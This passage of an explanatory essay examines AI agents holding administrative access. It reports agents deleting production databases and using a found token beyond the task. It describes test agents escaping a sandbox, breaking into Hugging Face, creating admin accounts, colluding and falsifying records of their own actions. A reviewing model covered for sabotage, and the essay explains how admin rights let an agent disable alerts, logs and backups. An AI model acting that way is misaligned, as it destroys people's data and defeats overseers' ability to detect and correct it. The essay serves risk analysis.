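In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had been involved. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro carry out certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

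Amazon published a rebuttal on its website the next day. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also stressed that only one service had failed, in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had enquired about it.

In both accounts, an engineer had more rights than AWS intended, and AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access afterwards. The accounts disagree about Kiro's role. Amazon's statement does not mention a deletion, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied one. Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length. The claims of a deletion and a 13-hour interruption therefore depend on the newspaper's sources. Neither account explains what problem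 Kiro was supposed to solve.

Amazon told The Decoder that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. If so, someone had either relaxed that setting or approved the steps that caused the outage. Both would count as user error, but in the second case the approval prompt failed to prevent the damage.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving Amazon's coding tool Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon also said more narrowly that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and its statement to the outlet mentioned safeguards introduced after "these events", in the plural. Something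 may have gone wrong in an internal system that Amazon does not count as part of AWS, but the public statements do not settle this.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Most of what is known comes from a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote it just over a day later, when he believed three months of data were gone and had already contacted lawyers.

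The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company's cloud provider. For this it needed another credential, and it found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume contained the production data and its backups, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

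When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation calls for the same caution as the Replit agent's confession, although such a guess would explain the command. The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requests them. Read literally, the rule did not cover a request to a storage provider, so PocketOS was relying on the model to generalise from it.

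Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the command and the breadth of the token, but disputes Crane's complaint that every Railway token is effectively root. He says customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that Railway's token creation process made the broadest token the easiest to get. He also says that the backups only looked unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company keeps further copies at another site.

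Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed publicly on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since added a delay before such deletions take effect. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, which matches Crane's first post but not the later outcome. The deletion still disrupted Crane's customers on the Saturday, when people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

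Press reports also differ on what the agent had been asked to do. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* says its task was to fix the credential mismatch, while Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, says PocketOS was using it on live infrastructure. The difference matters for judging the agent. It chose a terrible remedy either way, but if it came across the mismatch during other work, it also gave itself a new task. Crane's account, in which the agent was working on a task in staging, is better evidence because the two articles retell his post, and he later went through the session log on screen for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry also describes a task in staging.

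### A production database in place of a scratch copy, July 2026

In July 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped his website's database. Alexander Antipov (2026) retold the post on the Russian security site SecurityLab in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer was reworking pages that compare software tools. He had connected the agent directly to the production database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

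The agent used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through a series of saved steps called migrations. Its "migrate diff" command compares two versions of a structure. To do so, it may need a shadow database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds by replaying the migrations. The agent supplied the production database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the production database and rebuilt it from an outdated folder of migrations.

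The reset affected all 22 tables. Almost 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with users, reviews and ratings. Two tables vanished because the old migrations did not include them. The agent noticed a problem, stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. He recovered part of the data from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild and refill the site, which was a personal project. No independent party has confirmed the details.

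A command called "diff" normally only displays differences, so an operator who approved commands by name might well have approved this one. The deletion was a side effect of setting one option to the wrong value. A read-only account on the production database or a separate database for the agent would have prevented it.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar accident in August, in which the same model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

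### The television season, October 2026

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the competition show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the cause was an AI agent that the production company, Mastiff, had given access to its server. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the raw footage survived but the backup system failed, so editors have to cut the whole season again.

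TV4's explanation changed during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first cited a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said no agent had acted on its own. In the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Observator News quotes Lindqvist in *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* as saying the AI story was untrue, but Digital Trends judged in *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* that she had not entirely ruled out AI involvement.

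"The human factor" could mean that someone deleted the wrong folder by hand, or that someone gave an agent access to the folder and a careless instruction, although TV4's phrase "not AI" makes the second reading less likely. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* lists what remains unknown, including what the agent's task was, if there was one. The case is therefore poor evidence about AI, though it is good evidence that a backup failed.

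### The cases side by side

| Case | Task | Rights | Apparent mistake | Action | Missing barrier | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's desktop, 2024 | Connect to another computer | Account with sudo | Treated available updates as part of the job | Upgraded the system, edited boot settings | A stopping point; approval for sudo | Not stated |
| Replit, July 2025 | Help build an application | Write access to the live database | Unclear | Deleted the database during a freeze | Enforced freeze; separate development database | Restored by rollback, according to Lemkin |
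| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 (Kiro's role disputed) | Certain changes, not specified | The engineer's own, broader than intended | Reportedly, that rebuilding was the best fix | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Second person's approval; narrower role | Service returned, reportedly after 13 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging, according to Crane | Account-wide token found in a file | Took the volume to belong to staging | Deleted production data and backups | Narrow token; confirmation or delay | Data recovered within about three days |
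| Opus 5 database, July 2026 | Rework pages, fix the database | Direct production access | Gave production as the scratch copy | Reset 22 tables | Read-only role; test database | Partial |
| Television season, October 2026 (AI's role disputed) | Unknown | Reportedly, access to the production server | Unknown | Edited season deleted | Working backup | Raw footage only |

In the PocketOS and Opus 5 cases, the agent seems to have mistaken something valuable for something disposable. The commands worked as designed, but the agent ran them on the wrong object. The failed repairs in SRE-Marathon were different, because there the agents usually chose a remedy that did not work.

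Most of the outcomes were less severe than they look in the table. Much of the data was recovered, but this depended largely on arrangements outside the agent's reach. PocketOS had no usable recent backup of its own and recovered from copies that its founder did not know existed.

### Could a person or a script have done the same?

Amazon argues that an engineer with the misconfigured role could have caused the same outage by hand, so the fault lay in the role. The same argument applies to the other cases. Anyone who held the PocketOS token could have deleted the volume, and a token with narrower rights would have prevented the damage whether a person or an agent held it. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have so much access to production without peer review.

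The argument is sound as advice on what to repair. But Amazon also told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. That follows only if a person or script with the same rights would have been about as likely to misuse those rights. How likely this is varies a lot between the cases.

A script written to add and remove web domains could have used the PocketOS token for years without deleting anything else, because its code would have contained no command to do so. The token's excessive rights were a hidden defect that became dangerous when an agent able to compose any request found the token. Abdelwahab notes that the API gave the agent the same answer it would have given an automated deployment job, but a deployment job does not search unrelated files for a token and then devise a use for it. In Shlegeris's case, too, a script written to find the desktop computer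 and connect to it would have stopped once it connected.

People are a closer comparison because they can improvise as agents do. A tired developer might well paste the wrong address into Prisma, and that would have emptied the production database too. Amazon's argument holds almost completely in this case.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes an accident that happened while developer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to AWS. He was using Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that builds infrastructure from written descriptions. Claude advised him against putting the site on the same infrastructure as an existing one, but he wanted to save the cost of a second setup. He then forgot to supply the state file, in which Terraform records what already exists, so the agent created duplicates of existing resources. Grigorev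 told it to identify the duplicates and uploaded the missing file. He expected the agent to finish the clean-up first, but it used the file to run a "destroy" operation, which removed both websites, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day.

A person working without an agent could have made all of those mistakes. But someone running "destroy" by hand would have had a reason to think about what the state file described, while Grigorev had delegated that step and was assuming what the agent would do next. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan and carries out destructive steps himself.

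PocketOS is a harder case for Amazon's view. An engineer who hit a credential mismatch in staging could have searched the files for a stronger token and deleted a volume on a guess, but most would have asked a colleague or requested a new credential. American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) blames the missing controls, and adds that a human developer would usually face several confirmation prompts and think seriously before deleting a production database. However, the protection depends on how the developer makes the deletion. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API at the time deleted immediately, so a person who sent the same request would have had no more protection than the agent.

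Abdelwahab says that, compared with people, agents work faster, can drift in how they interpret a task, and often lack an accurate idea of which system matters. He adds that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, while a person stops and asks for help. His employer's own API had carried out the deletion, so the company had an interest in drawing attention to the agent. The evidence that agents keep going after a mistake is also mixed, since Shlegeris's agent did so but the one in the Prisma accident stopped and reported the damage.

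Amazon has not published enough about the Cost Explorer outage to decide the question. Engineers routinely rebuild cloud environments, and one with the same role might have rebuilt this one. An engineer who knew that customers were using the service would probably have prepared a replacement before deleting anything. If the Financial Times has the facts right, the agent's decision turned a permission error into an outage. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review, would have been right in either case.

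### Why the cases give no accident rate

Amazon also said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that claim would require knowing how many operations agents and people each performed, and how many of those operations caused damage. Amazon may have these figures, but it hasn't published them.

Suppose a company has 50 outages in a year, 2 caused by agents and 48 by people. If agents made 2 per cent of the changes to production, they caused about twice as many outages per change as people did. If they made 10 per cent of the changes, they caused well under half as many per change. The company can't tell which is true from the list of outages alone, because the list is the same in both cases. The comparison also has to account for difficulty, because companies may give agents simpler work than they give their engineers.

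Public reports about agents with broad access are almost all about accidents, because routine successes, such as restarting a service correctly, are logged but don't make the news. These reports therefore cannot show how often agents cause damage. Microsoft reported that its agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, but not how many of them the agent made worse. Benchmarks record every action, but SRE-Marathon gave its agents no tool that could delete a database, so it cannot show how often an agent would delete one.

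The number of accidents is uncertain too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, builds its records from published reports. Its record of the Cost Explorer outage, *Incident 1442* (2026), lists three news stories, a blog post and Amazon's rebuttal. The outage became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper, and the editors created the record in April 2026, almost four months after it happened. Similar losses that companies keep quiet do not appear in the database.

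Some victims also get more publicity than others. Shlegeris runs an AI safety organisation, Lemkin is a well-known investor, and Crane's story drew more than 50 million views across X and several news outlets, according to ServiceNow. A small firm that lost the same amount of data and restored it from a backup would have had little reason to tell anyone. But a famous accident can look like several, because dozens of outlets retell it with slightly different details.

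After the PocketOS accident, Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point hinted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* that many more such incidents were happening quietly inside companies. He may be right, but he gave no number, and his employer sells protection against such incidents. Crane's post lists earlier accidents with Cursor, including the loss of a user's dissertation. Investigators can use lists like this to ask for the logs behind each accident, but they can't add the lists up to get a rate, because nobody knows what the lists leave out or how often two of them contain the same event.

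SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, surveyed 1,100 developers about AI-generated code. TechTarget reports that 96 per cent did not trust it to be correct, yet only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. These answers suggest that developers commonly skip review. However, the survey concerned code rather than live operations, and its results do not show how often unchecked code caused harm.

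A company can measure how often its agents cause accidents if it can tell their operations from a person's. This is easy when an agent has its own account. When an agent inherits its operator's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did, the logs may attribute the agent's operations to the operator, and the company cannot reliably count the agent's accidents or its uneventful operations.

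## How could administrative access lead to loss of control?

In the accidents at Replit, PocketOS and elsewhere, people could still stop the agent, withdraw its rights and start repairs, so none of these was a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such scenarios are hypothetical, and experts disagree about how plausible they are. Administrative rights are relevant to this disagreement because they cover the systems that people use to keep control.

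### Error, misuse and unintended aims

Suppose that an agent deletes a company's backups. It may have mistaken them for old files, as in the accidental deletions. An outsider may have caused the deletion by stealing the agent's credentials or planting instructions in text that the agent read. Or the agent may have deleted the backups to further an aim that its operators did not set. An agent has an "aim" in this sense if it keeps working towards a result and adapts when something blocks it, whether or not it is conscious.

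The immediate damage is the same whether it comes from an error, an outsider or an agent with an unintended aim, but some cases may be harder to repair. After an error, nothing opposes the people restoring the data. An outsider may oppose them, but changing the credentials usually shuts the outsider out. An agent with an unintended aim may treat the repair as another obstacle, and may already have the access rights to bypass it.

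Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers or users. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can cause this. First, developers may reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. In one experiment, training a model with feedback on its answers made it better at convincing people that it was right, without making its answers more accurate. Second, a model may learn the wrong behavior from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place.

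*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives an example closer to administration. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists run long physics simulations on shared computers. An agent assigned to rescue a failed simulation could loosen the program's error tolerance or remove the diagnostic that reports the problem. The simulation would then finish, but the scientists would lose the evidence that its results were wrong.

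The causes can also combine. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might misuse a system by designing or instructing it to undermine human control, producing an agent with a hostile aim.

### What an administrator can change

When an agent misbehaves, its operators normally get an alert, read the logs to find out what happened, withdraw the agent's rights and restore what it damaged. Each step depends on a system that an administrator can change.

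| What operators rely on | What an administrator can do | What operators may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and alerts | Switch them off or raise their thresholds | The warning that something is wrong |
| Logs | Stop, edit or delete them | A reliable record of what happened |
| Accounts and permissions | Create accounts; remove other people's rights | The ability to shut the agent out |
| Backups | Delete them or shorten how long the system keeps them | An earlier state to return to |
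| Computing capacity | Start new machines; stop existing ones | Knowledge of where the agent is running; the machines that monitoring needs |

If an agent with narrow rights mistakenly deletes a database table, the alerts, logs and backups still work. An agent with administrative access can disable these by mistake too, leaving operators without the tools to detect and repair the damage.

An agent with administrative access can cause a loss of control without any hostile aim. Suppose a company asks an agent with full rights over its cloud account to reduce the monthly bill. The agent finds that stored logs cost money, so it keeps them for one day instead of ninety. It also removes an administrator account that nobody has used for a year, which the company was keeping for emergencies. A reviewer might approve either change, since the first saves money and the second tidies the account. If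 the agent later makes a serious error, the company will have less evidence of the cause and no emergency account to fall back on.

What an agent can control depends on the scope of its administrative rights. If a server sends copies of its logs to a separate machine, root access to the server alone does not give the agent control of those copies, but administrative rights over the whole cloud account may.

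### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that administrative access could lead to loss of control has four premises:

- **Capability:** an agent is able to undermine the systems that people use to oversee it.
- **Propensity:** in some situations it tends to do so.
- **Access:** it has rights over those systems, or can get them.
- **Slow detection:** people notice or react too late to stop it.

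Bengio and colleagues consider three factors necessary for loss of control: capability, propensity and an environment that gives the system access. Slow detection should be treated as a separate factor because some of the sceptics they cite expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others doubt that AI systems will ever have the necessary capabilities.

When the Safety Report appeared in February 2026, the evidence on capability came mostly from laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and later made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied files that researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues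 concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Their point about long tasks soon became outdated, since in July hundreds of agents at OpenAI worked together for several days.

Granting an agent administrative rights fully meets the access premise. It also partly meets the premise of slow detection, because an administrator can silence alerts. It lowers the capability the agent needs, because the agent does not have to break in. It does not give the agent a propensity to cause harm, but an agent with more rights has more opportunities to do damage if it has a bad tendency.

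A calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. A company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, or 3.65 million a year, and in one task per million an agent attempts an action that would weaken oversight, which makes 3.65 attempts a year. If every task runs with administrative rights and monitoring stops nine attempts in ten, one attempt succeeds about every three years. If only 2 per cent of tasks run with those rights, and attempts in the other tasks fail for lack of them, one succeeds about every 137 years with the same monitoring.

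The calculation treats each attempt as independent, which is probably its weakest assumption. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, and they may influence one another, so years could pass without an attempt and then hundreds could happen at once. The calculation also assumes that an agent without administrative rights cannot get them, but the July incident at OpenAI showed that some agents can.

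### Criticality, access and permissions

Bengio and colleagues use the term deployment environment for an AI system's use together with its technical and institutional setting. They single out three features of it:

- **Criticality** is the importance of the systems that the AI system interacts with. Their examples include energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms.
- **Access** means the channels and resources through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. This is narrower than the access premise above, which also covers rights.
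- **Permissions** are the actions it may take, such as running code or opening accounts.

In their example, an agent with access to cloud computing may be able to create new computing resources or copy model weights out of the company, while a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity, even if it runs on the same model.

An agent with administrator access to a company's main cloud account rates high on all three features, but the features can vary separately. An agent with root access to an isolated test server has broad permissions, but the server is not critical. A read-only agent at an electricity company has few permissions, even though it works in a critical setting. An operator can therefore reduce the risk without making the model itself safer, for example by withholding internet access or the right to create accounts.

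Bengio and colleagues expect some operators to face pressure to cut back on safeguards, including limits on permissions, when these are expensive or slow to develop. The gains that sellers advertise add to the pressure.

### Users of the infrastructure or builders of it

Most companies have a protection they did not design, because their agents usually run on models hosted by another company. If an online shop cancels its subscription, or the supplier refuses the agent's requests, the agent stops, whatever rights it had over the shop's servers. Any accounts it created would remain, but no model would be using them. An AI company that lets agents administer the computers on which its own models run does not have this protection, because the agents' rights extend to the machines that could shut them down.

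Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* examines whether AI companies will be pushed into this position. It distinguishes two sets of permissions. Under the safer set, agents use the company's computing cluster as its human researchers do. They submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs on which machine, and the infrastructure prevents each job from accessing anything outside its permissions. Under the more dangerous set, agents also rewrite the infrastructure, including the scheduler, the operating system's kernel and the network routers' software, and so build the barriers that are supposed to confine them.

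Companies have several reasons to choose the more dangerous arrangement. New hardware needs new low-level code, some of it critical to security, and agents may write it fastest. Agents might also speed up expensive computation by rewriting existing code. A company might even use agents to replace its infrastructure because it fears that its adversaries know of weaknesses in standard software.

Scarce computing power would also weaken the barriers, without any new code. Separating workers' computers protects workers from each other's mistakes and limits what each can reach, but it wastes some computing power. Human researchers accept the waste because it saves them time. If saving agents' time matters little and computing power is scarce, a company may put many agents on one machine with little separation. Tracking which agent passed information to which will then be harder.

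Redwood's author is unsure how strong these pressures will be, and guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from code that is not critical to security. Cheap AI labour might also help security, because agents could work under detailed permission rules that people would find too tedious. Even under the safer arrangement, an agent that prepares training data could corrupt it without exceeding its permissions.

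The essay makes an argument about incentives and offers no measurements, but its distinction between users and builders is still useful outside AI companies. The cluster-admin role lets an agent restart programs on a cluster, which makes it a user, and also edit the cluster's access rules, which makes it one of the builders.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the activity.

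The agents got out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They gained the equivalent of administrator rights on one cluster, reached production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' transcripts with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The models' written reasoning described the attack as outside their task and gave helping the other agents as a reason to take part.

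OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of three conditions. Some of the test's tasks appear to be impossible, the models persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their own work. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour, because models sometimes earned credit for completing a task by going outside its limits. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

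In both accounts the agents wanted a passing score, but the two reports differ on what they were looking for. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to cheat with. METR concludes that they mainly wanted clues about how the automatic scorer worked, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible.

On 26 June, agents in an earlier run of the same test gained administrator rights over an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents kept their access for more than a week, until OpenAI took the service offline after an outage. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

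On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model became administrators of an OpenAI cluster. They also obtained access tokens for the services that store the company's secrets and manage its cloud identities. No one had granted the agents these rights, and they had reached several of the systems in the table above. During the clean-up, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

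METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. These falsifications were small, obvious experiments, and in the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the message archive it relied on, but cannot rule this out, because OpenAI copied the archive after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it.

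Detection was slow. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI says that it has since begun monitoring models' reasoning, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, when it already knew what to look for.

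### The UK government's tests

Later that month, agents went beyond their task in tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI tested seven models and found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions took place on the live internet and affected real people and organisations.

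In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get the maintainer of a software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, the agent altered earlier records after people questioned its actions. AISI noticed the activity through general monitoring of network traffic and found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

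AISI had made the tests permissive on purpose. It gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what the models can do, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI also said that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", as quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

Accounts differ on what the agents knew about the limits. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI explained that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. OpenAI says its model's two actions used the internet in ways the test's instructions prohibited. Both could be true if the instructions ruled out some uses without listing everything forbidden. Breaking a clear rule is stronger evidence of a bad propensity than doing something the instructions didn't address,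 so what the agents were told affects how strong the evidence from the 19 actions is.

### What the cases leave open

In both incidents, the testers had asked the agents to hack something and had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks outside systems during the same test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That reduction might not be enough with many agents. Applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would leave about seven, or perhaps none if so few agents never found one another.

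In neither incident was the agent assigned to administer the system it harmed. The agents at OpenAI took administrative rights that nobody had given them, so the case does not show how an agent would behave if it were given those rights for routine maintenance. Maintenance seldom rewards breaking in, and it has fewer impossible tasks. But an operations agent may still face a repair that its permissions do not allow. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by finding a token with more permissions.

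The evidence that the agent aimed to escape human control is weak. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, while DeBardeleben argues that the system kept pursuing the same objective after the containment failed. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

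This was also not loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster and other infrastructure, but within days it had locked away the research model's weights, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the model. The incident gives some support to three of the premises: the agents could gain administrator rights, they tended to exceed their task under pressure, and people reacted slowly. But the agents did not use their rights to resist shutdown, and nobody knows how likely an agent would be to do so.

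### The insider-risk reply

A sceptic could reply that none of this needs a new theory. Companies have long employed administrators who could ruin them, and security engineers have developed controls for such insiders. These controls restrict each person's rights, require two people for sensitive actions, and log people's actions in records they cannot alter. On this view, if the controls work for staff, a company can apply them to agents.

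Much of the evidence supports this reply. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. Many of its research jobs shared one credential for the package service, a weakness security engineers would have recognised long before AI agents existed. In the British tests, ordinary network monitoring and a sceptical maintainer were enough. DeBardeleben also recommends familiar controls and calls much of the necessary work "ordinary reliability engineering".

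The reply is most convincing for errors and misuse by outsiders, because narrow rights limit the damage whatever the cause. It also works for a single misaligned agent that cannot alter its own logs or permissions.

Insider security measures that rely on consequences work less well on AI agents. DeBardeleben points out that a human administrator knows before acting that misconduct could end a career or lead to prison, and this affects the decision. An agent has no career to lose, and although its operators can retrain it or switch it off, that does not deter it in the same way. Giving agents a stake in their own survival might make matters worse, since they would then have a reason to resist shutdown. Because deterrence is weaker, a company has to rely more on prevention, which may still work.

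Requiring two people to approve an action relies on them seldom conspiring. Agents may conspire more often, which makes a second copy of the same model a poor substitute for a second person. METR identified 533 agents that had been active on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. DeBardeleben also describes a simulated experiment by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI model reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

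Agents also work faster than many companies have planned for. One dishonest administrator can try only a few things in a night, while hundreds of agents can try many and share what they learn. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert within a day of the first administrator-level compromise, but the people who received it misjudged its importance, a mistake that better tools alone would not have corrected.

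Employers have some safeguards with agents that they lack with staff. They can record everything an agent does and the reasoning it generates, test the same model thousands of times before giving it rights, and stop every copy at once. But these safeguards depend on the systems that provide them, and METR's doubts about the message archive show how an agent with administrator rights can weaken them.

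The reply fails most clearly in the arrangement that worries Redwood's author, because insider controls assume that someone other than the insider runs them. When an agent administers only one team's cluster, a company can keep logs, backups and the identity system in a separate account beyond the agent's reach, but that isn't possible when the agent's job is to administer those systems.

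## Can an agent see enough of a system to administer it safely?

An agent that pursues only its intended goals and has all the rights it needs can still do damage if it is wrong about the state of the system. Root access lets it read every file on a server, but a file does not show whether anyone still needs it. Human administrators have the same difficulty, and they cope partly by remembering how the system developed and partly by asking colleagues. An agent that has just started work can do neither unless someone has arranged for it to.

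### Why the picture is incomplete

A busy service handles too many requests for its operators to store a trace of each one, so they often keep only a sample. If they keep a random 1 per cent and a fault breaks 20 requests, the chance that they have no trace of any broken request is about 82 per cent (0.99^20). Metrics lose detail through averaging. A processor that is fully busy for three seconds and 20 per cent busy for the rest of the minute has an average load of 24 per cent, which would not set off an alarm. Telemetry also arrives late, so a graph may show a service as healthy for a while after it has failed.

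More data does not necessarily help an agent diagnose a failure. OpenRCA is a public set of 335 recorded failures in which an AI system has to name the cause. Half an hour of its telemetry comes to about 2 gigabytes, far more than a model can process at once, as Gopal and Krishnan (2026) explain in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* Yet each metric is recorded only about once a minute, so two events a few seconds apart look simultaneous and it is hard to tell which caused the other. Traces follow a request from program to program, so the machines the services run on produce none. Partly for this reason, a method that relies mainly on traces named the faulty component in only 8 of 70 cases.

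A running system can drift away from its configuration files, for example when someone raises a memory limit by hand during an outage and forgets to edit the file. Engineers call this configuration drift. An agent that reapplies the file to correct another setting will also undo the emergency repair. Comparing the file with the running system reveals the difference, but not which value the engineers want.

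Many dependencies have no label. Several programs may share a volume with a name like "data-2", with no record of which programs use it. Traces show only the connections that programs made while someone was recording. If only a monthly billing job reads a database, the database looks unused for the rest of the month.

A correct observation can also go out of date. An agent checks at 2:05 that no program is using a volume, another program starts using it at 2:06, and the agent deletes it at 2:07. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Ordinary scripts have this problem too, but a script usually acts within milliseconds of its check, while an agent may read many other things before it acts.

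The reason for a setting is often the hardest thing to find. A 47-second time limit looks arbitrary, and an agent trying to make a service respond faster might reduce it to 10 seconds. But an engineer may have chosen it years ago because a partner's system takes 45 seconds to answer at the end of each quarter. If the engineer never wrote that down and has since left, nobody will discover the reason until requests to the partner time out at the end of the quarter.

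### SREGym

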